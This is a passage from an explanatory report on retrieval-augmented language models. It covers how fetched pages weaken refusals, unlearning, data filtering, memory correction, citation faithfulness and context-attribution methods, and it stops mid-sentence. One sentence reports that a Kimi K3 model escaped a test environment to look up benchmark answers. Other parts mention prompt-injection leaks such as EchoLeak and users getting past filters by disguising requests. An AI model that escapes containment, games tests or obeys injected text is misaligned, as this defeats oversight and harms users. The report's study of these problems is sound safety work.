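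### Evidence on larger and newer models

Most of these results come from small open-weight models, and the newest commercial models in the studies date from 2025. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because sending them the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. They invite researchers with internal access to run the test, which seems the most practical way to get results for those models.

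Results from older commercial models give some reason to expect a smaller effect in current ones. In tests by Nawal and colleagues, opposing pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, compared with 0.45 for the open-weight models. But the scores of two Gemini models rose by 0.39 and 0.61, so commercial safety training doesn't guarantee a small effect. These figures exclude requests for copyrighted text, where the opposing pages often didn't match the request. Fetching and answering in one step made five of six commercial models worse, but DeepSeek V3 did better.

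Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most robust model that An and colleagues tested, gave about 17 unsafe answers to the 5,592 questions without documents and about 57 with them, calculated from the rates they report. Yu and colleagues tested Gemma models with between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were generally safer, but that retrieval weakened safety at every size.

A browsing model can also refuse a harmful request before it fetches anything. Nawal and colleagues gave 11 models harmful requests, an instruction to consult the web, and an optional tool for fetching pages. OpenAI's o4-mini used the tool for 1.4% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26.7%, and Qwen2.5-3B for 85.1%. Tests that always supply a page therefore overstate the danger of a model that rarely fetches pages for such requests. They are more realistic for products that always fetch documents,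 or when users paste in a link.

In *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to one set of harmful requests 16.2% of the time without retrieval, 29.1% when it could choose whether to search, and 44.3% when the system always retrieved documents.

Closed-book tests are a useful but imperfect guide to which model will be safest with documents. An and colleagues found that the ranking of models mostly stayed the same when documents were added. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, however, Qwen was the third safest of five models without documents and the least safe with relevant ones.

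### Mitigations and what they cost

Retrieved pages weaken refusals when they are relevant to the request, but irrelevant pages, which leave the model's safety intact, are useless. Nawal and colleagues tried two common ways of shortening pages and found that most of the rise in harm remained with both, because the shortened text was still about the same subject. In the six models tested, replacing pages with summaries cut the rise from 0.92 to 0.58 points, while giving the models only the best-matching passages cut it to 0.88.

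Safety instructions are easy to add but unreliable. Yu and colleagues told their systems to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check the answer afterwards. On one set of requests, this raised Llama 3.2's refusal rate with web search from 61% to 82%, the same as without search. Gemma 3 4B improved from 57% to 78%, still below its original 88%. On another set, the instructions lowered the refusal rate of GPT-4o mini with Wikipedia from 85% to 76%, though that difference may be due to chance.

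Filters work best when they check the user's request. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged only 39.4% of the most dangerous pages that Nawal and colleagues had collected, because many look innocuous on their own. Given the request and the page together, it caught 86.1% of harmful combinations and blocked none of 488 harmless ones. Given the request alone, it caught 97.1%. But a user can get past much of this protection by hiding the purpose of the request. When the researchers kept the pages but replaced the harmful request with a neutral one for a summary, the rate for request and page together dropped to 35.0%.

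Checking the finished answer with a filter removed more of the harm, lowering the share of harmful answers from 46.4% to 5.1%, with a false-positive rate of 21% to 25%. Every request in that test was harmful, so the false positives were acceptable replies to harmful requests, such as warnings. It remains unclear how often the filter would block answers to ordinary users.

Separating fetching from answering did not make models less useful in the one test that measured this. Seven models answered an average of 85.0% of trivia questions correctly when they fetched the page first, compared with 68.5% when they fetched and answered in one step. Separating the steps suits a product in which the user supplies a link. It is harder with a browsing model, because what it searches for usually depends on the question.

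Training produced the largest improvement. Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen models on about 79,000 ordinary questions and 12,000 harmful requests. They rewarded correct answers to the ordinary questions. For the harmful requests, a safe answer earned 1 to 4 points depending on how helpful it was, and an unsafe answer lost 1.5. They also gave a small reward for each safe search query and a small penalty for each unsafe one. For the scam request, the model would be rewarded for searching for how to report home-repair fraud and penalised for searching for ways to deceive homeowners.

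The table compares this with simpler measures, all on search systems built from Qwen2.5-7B. The last column gives accuracy on harmless trivia questions.

| System | Harmful answers | Trivia accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to answer correctly | 32.4% | 54.9% |
| The same, with unsafe queries blocked | 30.5% | 54.6% |
| The same, with unsafe documents removed | 31.7% | 55.1% |
| Trained for accuracy and safety together | 2.2% | 54.9% |

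The smaller Qwen2.5-3B improved less, from 51.4% to 14.3%. When the researchers left the points for helpfulness out of the training reward, the 7B model was about as safe, but the average helpfulness of its safe answers fell from 2.69 to 1.81 out of 4. The apparent conflict between safety and usefulness therefore depends partly on what the training rewards.

The trivia scores do not measure whether the trained model also refuses legitimate questions that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about an overdose. The system also searched only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which contains far less harmful material than the open web. Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model's weights. This would leave the model less to recall when it reads a relevant page, but it would not stop the model from repeating what the page contains.

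## Removing and correcting information

Text outside a model's weights is much easier to correct or delete than information learned in training. If a newspaper mistakenly reports that a court fined Marrow Lane Roofing and corrects the article a week later, a retrieving system that fetches the corrected article can give the right answer the same day. A closed-book model that learned the mistake in training will keep it until the developer changes the weights, and nobody can look up which of the billions of weights to change. Because outside text is so easy to change, it is also easy to give a model information that its developer deliberately left out of its training.

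### Deleting a document or changing the weights

The surest way to remove a text from a model's weights is to retrain the model without it. Retraining is far too expensive to do for every complaint, so researchers mostly work on approximate methods, as *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) explains. These methods, known as unlearning, try to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on the text.

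Recent tests suggest that unlearning often hides information without removing it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) took Llama 2 models that had unlearned some text and trained them on that text again. Models treated with any of three common unlearning methods quickly recovered the information. The paper's own method slowed the recovery but still fell short of retraining without the text. Someone who already has the text gains little from making a model relearn it, but the fast recovery suggests that much of the information never left the weights.

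Another weakness matters more to a firm like the roofer. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a model can often infer an unlearned fact from related facts it retains. A model that has unlearned the fine might still link the firm to a court case and the case to a fine. The developer would have to remove enough of these related facts that the model could no longer infer the fine from the rest.

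It is also hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) found traces of unlearned information in models' internal activity and calls the apparent success of existing methods "an illusion of forgetting". *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) examined methods that change only the prompt and found that the measures their inventors reported can greatly overstate how well the methods work, especially when there is a lot to forget.

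Deleting a document from a store is simpler than removing its influence from a trained model, because the system can no longer fetch it. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) designed a system around this difference. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model only on text that carried little legal risk, such as old books, court decisions and freely licensed code. They put riskier text, including copyrighted books, news and private emails, in a separate store, which the system searched as it generated text, using the nearest-neighbour method of Khandelwal and colleagues. If an author objected, the operator could delete the author's books from the store, and they would no longer influence the output.

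The store made up for most of what the model had missed in training. Average perplexity on eight kinds of text fell from 19.0 to 12.0, close to the 11.3 of Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on riskier text. Pasting retrieved passages into the context, which is how most products now use retrieval, lowered perplexity only to 16.9. Newer models are probably better at using their context, so the gap may be smaller today.

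To test deletion, the researchers measured how well the system predicted each of the seven Harry Potter books. Average perplexity was 12.9 with the other six books in the store, 16.5 with none of them, and 17.4 for the model without a store. Deleting the books therefore removed about four fifths of the store's benefit, and the rest came from other authors' books.

This result depends on the model never having trained on the books. Later retrieval systems widely adopted the outside store but not SILO's restricted training. Their models have usually trained on much of the public web, so a document's contents may remain in the weights after an operator deletes it from the store. Min and colleagues also acknowledge that SILO does not stop a model from copying protected text out of the store, and that the operator may still need permission to keep the text there.

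### Where deleted information survives

A model can state facts from its weights that are missing from its store, as Lewis and colleagues' system sometimes did. A false claim can also survive on websites that copied the original article, or in a search company's stored copies. Several AI search products kept citing Liu and colleagues' planted articles for days after the researchers deleted them.

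Some agents create further copies by saving facts and summaries from the documents they read for use in later sessions. If the homeowner's assistant has noted that a court fined Marrow Lane Roofing, the newspaper's correction does not change the note. This happens even though nobody has attacked the system and the article was a genuine source when the assistant read it.

*When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) cites a test by Shen and colleagues of five memory systems, none of which enforced the withdrawal of a record every time. Two could return the withdrawn record along with its replacement, and both ranked the withdrawn one first, though one did so only after the testers overrode its default filter.

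Chu's study, from October 2026, compared repairing an agent's memory with rereading the current documents. Two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, compiled medication lists from public intensive-care records. For each of 13 patients, Chu replaced one drug order with one of double the strength. The table shows how many of the 13 lists gave the new strength.

| What the system did after the change | Qwen | Mistral |
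|---|---|---|
| Read the current documents again | 13 | 13 |
| Rebuilt its whole memory | 8 | 9 |
| Repaired only the affected notes | 9 | 8 |
| Deleted the affected notes without replacing them | 0 | 0 |
| Kept using the old notes | 0 | 0 |

With the old notes, each model gave the outdated strength for 8 of the 13 patients. Rebuilding and repairing put the new strength into memory, but the models still left it off the list in 18 cases, even though it was in their prompts. In 16 of these cases, the model had already omitted that drug before the change, so the failure probably had more to do with how the models used their notes than with the repair.

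Re-reading the documents had a drawback too, because the models left out other drugs more often. Qwen listed the new strength and every other drug for 9 patients when it re-read the documents and for 8 when it used repaired memory. Mistral did so for 10 and 7. Differences this small could be due to chance. In a follow-up with 19 other patients, re-reading again picked up every new strength, but none of the four main comparisons with memory was statistically significant.

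When Chu withdrew a record entirely, no method listed the withdrawn drug in 288 attempts. This mainly confirms that the software worked, since every method had removed the record and the notes that came from it. The software could remove those notes because it had recorded which document each one came from. If an assistant saves a statement about Marrow Lane Roofing without its source, the operator has no reliable way to find the statement when the article changes.

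Memory is supposed to save the cost of reading everything again. Let $F$ be the extra tokens that a memory system has used on taking and repairing notes before its later answers begin, $m$ the tokens per later answer with memory, and $r$ the tokens per answer with re-reading. After $k$ answers, the extra cost of memory is

$$\Delta C(k) = F + k\,(m - r)$$

Memory can save tokens overall only if $m$ is smaller than $r$. On the short hospital records, this was true in one of 12 combinations of model, record size and type of memory, because the notes were usually longer than the records. In that one case, $F$ was 8,213 tokens and memory saved 12.6 tokens per answer, so it would have taken about 652 answers to make up for $F$.

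Chu then lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens by adding irrelevant documents. It now took 2 to 14 answers for memory to become cheaper than re-reading everything, partly because the note-taking step often hit its length limit and missed some of the material. Re-reading only the relevant documents was cheapest at every length.

That makes re-reading a sensible default for an organisation that knows which of its records matter to a question. Re-reading is less practical for a browsing model, which would have to search the web again and might not find the same pages.

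### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers sometimes want a model never to learn certain information, such as how to make a biological weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered text. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8% of the main training data. A weaker version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless documents late in training.

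The researchers tested the models on biology questions that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge. They also resisted training on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can train it further.

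The protection from filtering largely disappeared when the models could read the information in their context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and supplied the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered ones. Circuit-breaking, which trains a model so that dangerous subjects disrupt its internal processing, was more effective. Models with this training struggled even when the context contained the answer. No combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

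O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Hacking may also be hard to filter out, because much of it relies on ordinary programming skill.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026) points out that once people have copies of a model's weights, its developer can do little to monitor its use or update its safeguards.

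In Moonshot's test of how well models exploit real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the filtered version that was released solved 81%. The previous model, K3, solved 33.3%. Filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

Several factors likely explain the small effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with further training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company removed the material only from the later stages, so whatever K3 had learned earlier presumably remained. Moonshot also kept the general coding data. The test gave the model each program's source code and a hint about the flaw, so success depended more on skill than on remembered facts.

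### What filtering still protects against

Filtering training data changes a model's weights but not the text it can fetch. If a closed-book model never learned a fact, the user has to supply it or the model has to work it out, whereas a browsing model can look it up. Constantin reports that K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 to look up a benchmark's answers online.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little danger when the information is easy to find, since the user could search for it without help. This is true of a single fact in a readable abstract, but a capable model could also collect details from dozens of papers and explain them to someone who could not follow the originals.

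The experiment does not show whether a filtered model could find and combine sources for a complicated project. Its questions were designed to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, and the model received the right abstract each time. A model that has learned little about a subject might struggle to choose search terms, recognise a useful paper, or notice that two methods are incompatible. Filtering may therefore protect more against complicated projects than the test suggests. It also leaves the model with less to add from memory when a relevant page makes it less likely to refuse.

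More protection remains when the developer hosts the model, because the developer can inspect search queries and block pages. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep sensitive knowledge in a database and open it only to trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. SILO uses a similar design for copyrighted text. Restricting access this way doesn't work for an open-weight model, because users can connect the model to any search tool or database.

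### Private documents

A document store also lets an operator control who sees what, because ordinary software can check which documents a user has permission to read before the system retrieves any. Operators can't apply this check to information in the model's weights, because the model uses the same weights for every user.

Telling the model which documents to use is a poor substitute for keeping the others out of its context. Chu's prompts said that only pharmacy records counted for the medication list. When Chu added a treatment record that named another drug, Mistral included that drug for 4 of 20 patients even when it re-read the documents, but Qwen never did. If the user has no right to see a record, the software should keep it out of the context.

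Once a private document is in the context, the model may repeat it word for word, or an injected instruction may make the model send it to an outsider, as in the EchoLeak attack. Models can also reproduce private passages memorised in training. A leak from a document store is more likely to be complete and exact, because the text is in the context. But the operator can list the documents at risk, restrict access to them and delete them, whereas a developer can't list everything a model has memorised, and removing any of it involves the problems of unlearning.

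The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people rights to see, correct and erase data about them. Min and colleagues argue that a store fits these rights well. This is true of the store itself, but an operator asked to erase someone's data would also have to search the agent's saved notes, any cached copies and the logs of past answers.

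## What citations show and do not show

An operator who wants to correct a wrong answer must first find out where it came from, and would naturally start with the sources it cites. Suppose a chatbot tells the homeowner that a court fined Marrow Lane Roofing, and links to a newspaper report. The link may lead nowhere, or the report may say that the court cleared the firm. Even if the report does describe the fine, it may not have affected the answer, because the model could have generated the claim from what it learned in training and added a matching link.

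Readers can click a citation to find out whether the link is dead or leads to a page that contradicts the answer. But they can't tell from the answer and the page alone whether the page influenced the answer, because the text would look the same either way.

Models that write references from memory often invent them. PsyPost describes a test in which researchers asked an AI model for six literature reviews and looked up all 176 citations in databases such as Google Scholar and PubMed. Nearly one-fifth were fabricated. A system that retrieves sources should invent fewer, because its software can limit citations to addresses that the search returned.

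### Supported and faithful citations

A citation is supported if the page backs the claim, and faithful if the page also influenced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give a formal definition. Let $A$ be the set of retrieved documents in the model's context, $s$ a statement in its answer, and $a$ the document it cites for that statement. The citation $(s, a)$ is faithful if

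- $a$ is in $A$,
- $a$ supports $s$, and
- $a$ had a causal effect on $s$.

Suppose a model says that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and its context contains one document that states this and another about Berlin's nightlife. The claim is supported if the model cites the first document, but not if it cites the second. Even a supporting citation is faithful only if the model used the document to produce its answer. Wallat and colleagues call a citation post-rationalised if the model got the answer from its training and then looked for a document to match it.

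Schreieder and colleagues counted 126 approaches that use outside documents. Of these, 18% write the answer first and then search for sources. Such post-hoc citations can support a claim but can't be faithful, because the model had not seen the page when it wrote the claim. Another 58% retrieve documents before writing, which makes faithful citations possible but doesn't guarantee them.

### Audits of support

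Most audits measure whether the cited sources support an answer, because auditors can check this by comparing the two. In 2023, Nelson Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check the answers of four early AI search engines. According to Abbas and colleagues, the citations fully supported only about half of the sentences.

In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review published the Tow Center's test of eight AI search tools. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, although a Google search for each excerpt returned the original article in the first three results. Some tools invented links or cited copies of the article on other sites. The test measured whether a tool could identify the source of a quotation,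 not whether a cited page supports a claim.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, professional journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, which the EBU describes as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini and less than 25% for each of the others. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%, so Gemini accounts for much of the overall rate.

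Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, reach more than two billion people. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 of them in March and April 2026 by sending Google 55,393 trending searches. They used a language model to split the summaries into 98,020 individual claims and compare each claim with all the pages its summary cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

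Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. A more serious problem is that the researchers did not collect the text of pages on Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms. If those pages backed every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the rate, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them.

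Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found much weaker support in AI Overviews about health. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from a medical test set and used a small classifier to compare statements with the pages cited for them. After correcting for the classifier's errors, they estimate that the pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements. Of all statements, cited or not, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One summary's advice to a parent, to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, appeared on none of the cited pages.

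Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, but the gap between the two studies doesn't show that AI Overviews became less reliable over the summer, because their methods differed. Xu and colleagues checked only 74 summaries, all answering popular searches, and counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the summary backed it. Agnoli and colleagues asked detailed questions, half of them more than 30 words, and checked each statement against the pages cited for it. Their classifier was also less reliable, agreeing with human coders on 81% of a sample.

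None of these audits' rates can be ranked against another's, because they count different things. Even within one study, the choice of unit matters. Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of claims lacked support, but 58.1% of summaries contained at least one such claim. A summary had about 13 claims on average. If the unsupported ones were scattered at random, the share of summaries with at least one would be about

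$$1 - 0.89^{13} \approx 0.78$$

The lower observed share means that unsupported claims cluster in certain summaries.

### What a support score leaves out

A model can score well on support by citing sources for claims that nobody needs to check. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long a character named Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The model attaches citations to the word "novel" and to the book's title but not to the answer, three months. Even if all of those citations are sound, the user still doesn't know which page gives the length of the coma.

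A page can also support a claim and still be a poor source for it. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, give the example of a science-fiction film script cited for the concept of inertia. They asked people to rate the citations in 1,000 answers. A standard automatic measure of support correlated only 0.22 with these ratings, while a measure that also considered the uncited sources and the rest of the answer reached 0.67.

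A claim can also be false even when its source supports it. Agnoli and colleagues graded the health summaries against physicians' criteria and found no relation between a summary's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. TechSpot describes a test by the AI company Oumi in which some accurate AI Overviews linked to pages with wrong information, and some inaccurate ones linked to pages with the right answer. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) describes another case, in which a linked Wikipedia page gave both 1986 and 1987 as the founding year of the Bob Marley Museum.

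### Testing for influence

To find out whether a page influenced a claim, researchers have to change what the model reads and run it again. Wallat and colleagues did this with Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents and cite them. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and repeated the question. The phrase alone is not evidence, so a model that cites documents for their content should ignore it.

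When the model repeated its earlier statement, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the phrase was in a random document, 57% if it was in a document the model had considered relevant but had not cited, and 55% if it was in one the model had cited for something else.

The paper concludes that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised. This figure comes from a test designed to provoke the behaviour, so it does not estimate how many everyday citations are unfaithful. The model may also have taken its answer from the original passage and added the altered document as an extra source. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they would need more models and datasets to generalise.

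### Claims from memory with citations attached

*Cited but Unused*, published in November 2026, is better evidence of how often models cite pages they didn't use. Abbas and colleagues gave six small open-weight models 800 questions, each with five retrieved passages. They then replaced a number in the passages, usually a year, with a false one, and counted a claim as coming from memory if the model still gave the original number. For example, after they changed a film's date to 1952, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the correct year, 1977, and cited three of the passages.

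The table shows how many claims came from memory, and how often the models cited a passage for claims of each kind.

| Model | Claims from memory | Citation rate, claims from memory | Citation rate, claims from passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
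| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The two smallest models often gave no citations. The other four cited passages about as often for claims they made from memory as for claims they took from the passages, so readers could tell almost nothing about where a claim came from by whether it had a citation.

Abbas and colleagues then looked for a way to detect claims from memory without altering the passages and rerunning the model. They first tried entailment checkers, models that judge whether one text follows from another and are a standard tool for measuring support. They scored each method by the probability that it would rank a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. Four entailment checkers averaged 0.53, where random guessing would score 0.5.

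The paper's explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so a test for agreement can't reveal that the answer came from memory. This is convincing for ordinary use, where the page and the model's memory usually match, but it can't fully explain this result, because the researchers had removed the remembered number from every passage. Qwen2.5-7B made 35 claims from memory, and none of the passages it cited for them contained the number it gave. Of the cited claims drawn from the passages, 96.5% cited a passage that contained the number. Searching the cited passages for the number would therefore have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checkers evidently overlooked a wrong year in a passage that otherwise matched, which is a worrying weakness in tools meant to measure support.

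The best detectors compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, and their scores averaged 0.79. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score dropped from 0.76 to 0.67 when the detector also had to identify the disputed number.

That is too weak for most practical uses. Suppose an operator flags a share $b$ of all claims as possibly from memory, and a share $p$ of the flags are right. If missing a claim from memory is $c$ times as bad as flagging a sound citation, the net benefit is

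$$b\,[\,p\,c - (1-p)\,] = b\,[\,p\,(1+c) - 1\,]$$

This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $1/(1+c)$. If both errors are equally bad, more than half of the flags have to be correct, but at most 45% of the detector's flags were. If a miss is five times as bad, one correct flag in six is enough to break even. Flagging 35% of Qwen2.5-14B's claims would then reduce the total harm from errors by 46%, but readers would have to check all the flagged claims, most of which would be sound.

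The detector's main weakness is that it measures whether the model can answer without the passages, not whether it used them. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of 425 claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of those 220. Whether the passages influenced these 191 claims depends on the comparison, because changing the passages changed the answer, but removing them would apparently have left it the same. The formal definition requires a causal effect but doesn't specify which comparison to use.

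The range of 1.2% to 15.7% applies to small models and to claims that contain a number. On two other sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B's rate was only 4.5% and 2.4%, but these figures are based on four and three claims, respectively. The researchers also had to discard 19% to 24% of records as undecided. The rate was lower when the false years were closer to the true ones, and for Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 5.4% to 12.6% when the prompt included four worked examples instead of none.

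Three volunteers who judged a sample without seeing the automatic labels agreed with 77% to 82% of them. When most of the volunteers disagreed with a label, they had nearly always attributed to the model's memory a claim that was not labeled that way. By their judgment, the true rate of claims from memory would be higher than the labeled rate.

### How one model decides to cite

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examined what happens inside a model when it adds a citation. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is. They gave it each question once with a sentence that answered it and once with an unrelated sentence, and told it to cite only information it got from the document. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured after each change whether the model was more likely to open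 a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

Many parts of the model contributed to the decision to cite. At one early step, the model's internal activity at the word "Uganda" in the question differed depending on whether the document also mentioned Uganda or was about something else. Copying this activity between runs was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question's wording was identical in both. The activity at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than expected.

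The model therefore seems to cite a document largely because the document and the question name the same thing, through a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. This could also explain why Command R+ cited documents that merely contained a pasted phrase.

Another experiment supports this separation. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the parts of the model that promote citing, it added more than 90% of the citations it had missed, and the accuracy of its answers hardly changed. A developer could apparently make this model cite more often without making it rely more on its sources. They tested one small model, mostly with a single document, and did not trace how it produces its answers, so the idea of two parallel processes remains an inference.

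### Investigators and readers need different things

Suppose the newspaper's report of the fine was wrong. An investigator follows the chatbot's link, finds the report, and concludes that it caused the chatbot's error. The newspaper publishes a correction, and everyone considers the matter closed. But if the model learned about the fine in training, or read about it in a forum post and cited the newspaper instead, the chatbot may keep repeating the claim. The citation would then have misled the investigator about what caused the error and how to fix it, even though the newspaper's report supported the claim.

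The list of sources may also omit the page that most influenced the answer. If a hidden instruction in a review page led the model to warn customers about a firm, the model could cite other pages instead to support the warning. An investigator needs everything that was in the model's context and a way to estimate how much each part affected the answer.

The homeowner only wants to know whether a court fined the firm. If the link leads to a reliable report of the fine, it doesn't matter whether the model read the report before or after choosing its answer, just as an encyclopedia reader doesn't need to know whether the writer knew a fact before looking up the reference. A court record that supports the claim is more useful to the homeowner, even if the model didn't base its answer on it, than a competitor's forum post that the model did use.

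An answer can cite its sources faithfully and still be absurd. After Abbas and colleagues changed the date in the passages they gave Qwen2.5-7B, the model wrote that the first iPhone came out on 29 June 1967 and cited two of those passages.

Post-hoc citation can hide contrary evidence from readers. If the model generates the claim about the fine from its training and then cites the one page out of five that mentions it, the homeowner may never learn that the other four report that the court cleared the firm. Checking the link would only make the homeowner more confident in the mistake. For an important decision, the homeowner should also run a separate search.

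### How often people open the sources

Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), a comment article in the journalism trade publication Press Gazette. The share of citations that people open is probably much lower, because someone who clicks occasionally could also answer yes.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Searches that ended without a click rose by 33%, and users were no more satisfied. This suggests that many people stop reading at the summary, though the experiment doesn't show how often users open the citations.

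A source's name may reassure people who never open the page. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey that links trust in AI answers to the news brands they cite. News publishers benefit from that conclusion, but if it is right, a respected newspaper's name could make a false claim more convincing even when the article contradicts it. Operators therefore can't rely on readers to catch unsupported claims. They would have to check that the sources support the answer before showing it, using a checker that can detect an error as small as a wrong year.

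## Tracing which text influenced an answer

Suppose a chatbot that searched the web tells the homeowner that a court fined Marrow Lane Roofing, and the operator wants to know where the statement came from. The source may be a page in the model's context, documents in its training data, or both. Context attribution estimates how much each part of the context changed the output, and training-data attribution does the same for particular training documents. Testing the context takes far less computation, because the operator can delete a page from the prompt and rerun the model within seconds, while deleting a training document means training the model again.

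### Deleting parts of the context

The simplest form of context attribution is leave-one-out. The operator keeps the answer $y$ fixed, deletes one passage $z_i$ from the fetched text $D$, and calculates how likely the model would now be to write the same answer. The passage's score is the drop in likelihood:

$$\text{LOO}_i = p(y \mid x, D) - p(y \mid x, D \setminus \{z_i\})$$

The model does not write a new answer, so random variation between runs does not affect the score. The same calculation works for a single sentence of the answer. Leave-one-out takes one run per passage, which is practical for five web pages but slow for a long context divided into sentences.

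Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the number of runs by deleting many sentences at once. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Delete a random set of them, with each sentence equally likely to stay or go, and record the likelihood $f$ of the original answer. Repeat this, for example, 32 times.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the likelihood from which sentences were present.
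4. Use each sentence's weight in that linear model as its score.

The linear model has the form

$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ was present and 0 if it was not. The left side is the log odds of the answer, which suit a linear model better than probabilities because they have no upper or lower limit. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, also penalises large weights, so most of them end up at zero. This is why so few runs are enough: usually only a handful of sentences matter. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the method needed 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences and found two that were mainly responsible for the answer.

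With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative tested on question answering and news summaries. One alternative used the model's attention weights, internal numbers that set how much each token draws on earlier ones. Attention weights did almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so they are not a dependable shortcut. In tests with injected instructions, ContextCite gave the injected text the highest score more than 95% of the time. It could therefore help an investigator find a hidden note against the roofer, if someone already suspects the answer.

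ContextCite has no guarantee of accuracy. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved that an algorithm can estimate every leave-one-out score to within a permitted error, using a number of model evaluations that does not depend on the context's length. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles that number. The proof assumes that the output responds smoothly as the model gives a token gradually less weight, and the researchers found signs of this in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. Each evaluation calculates derivatives inside the model, so it takes more compute than an ordinary run and requires access to the weights.

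### When two pages say the same thing

Leave-one-out can fail badly when pages repeat each other. Suppose passages A and B both report the fine, and the likelihood of the answer is as follows (the figures are invented):

| Passages in the context | Likelihood of the answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 |
| A only | 0.87 |
| B only | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

Deleting passage A lowers the answer's likelihood from 0.90 to 0.88, so A's leave-one-out score is 0.02. Passage B's score is 0.03. Deleting both lowers the likelihood by 0.70, so an operator who saw only the individual scores would wrongly conclude that neither passage mattered.

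Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this mistake. They add the passages one at a time in every possible order and average the increase that each passage brings. If A comes first, it raises the likelihood from 0.20 to 0.87, and if it comes second, from 0.88 to 0.90. The averages are

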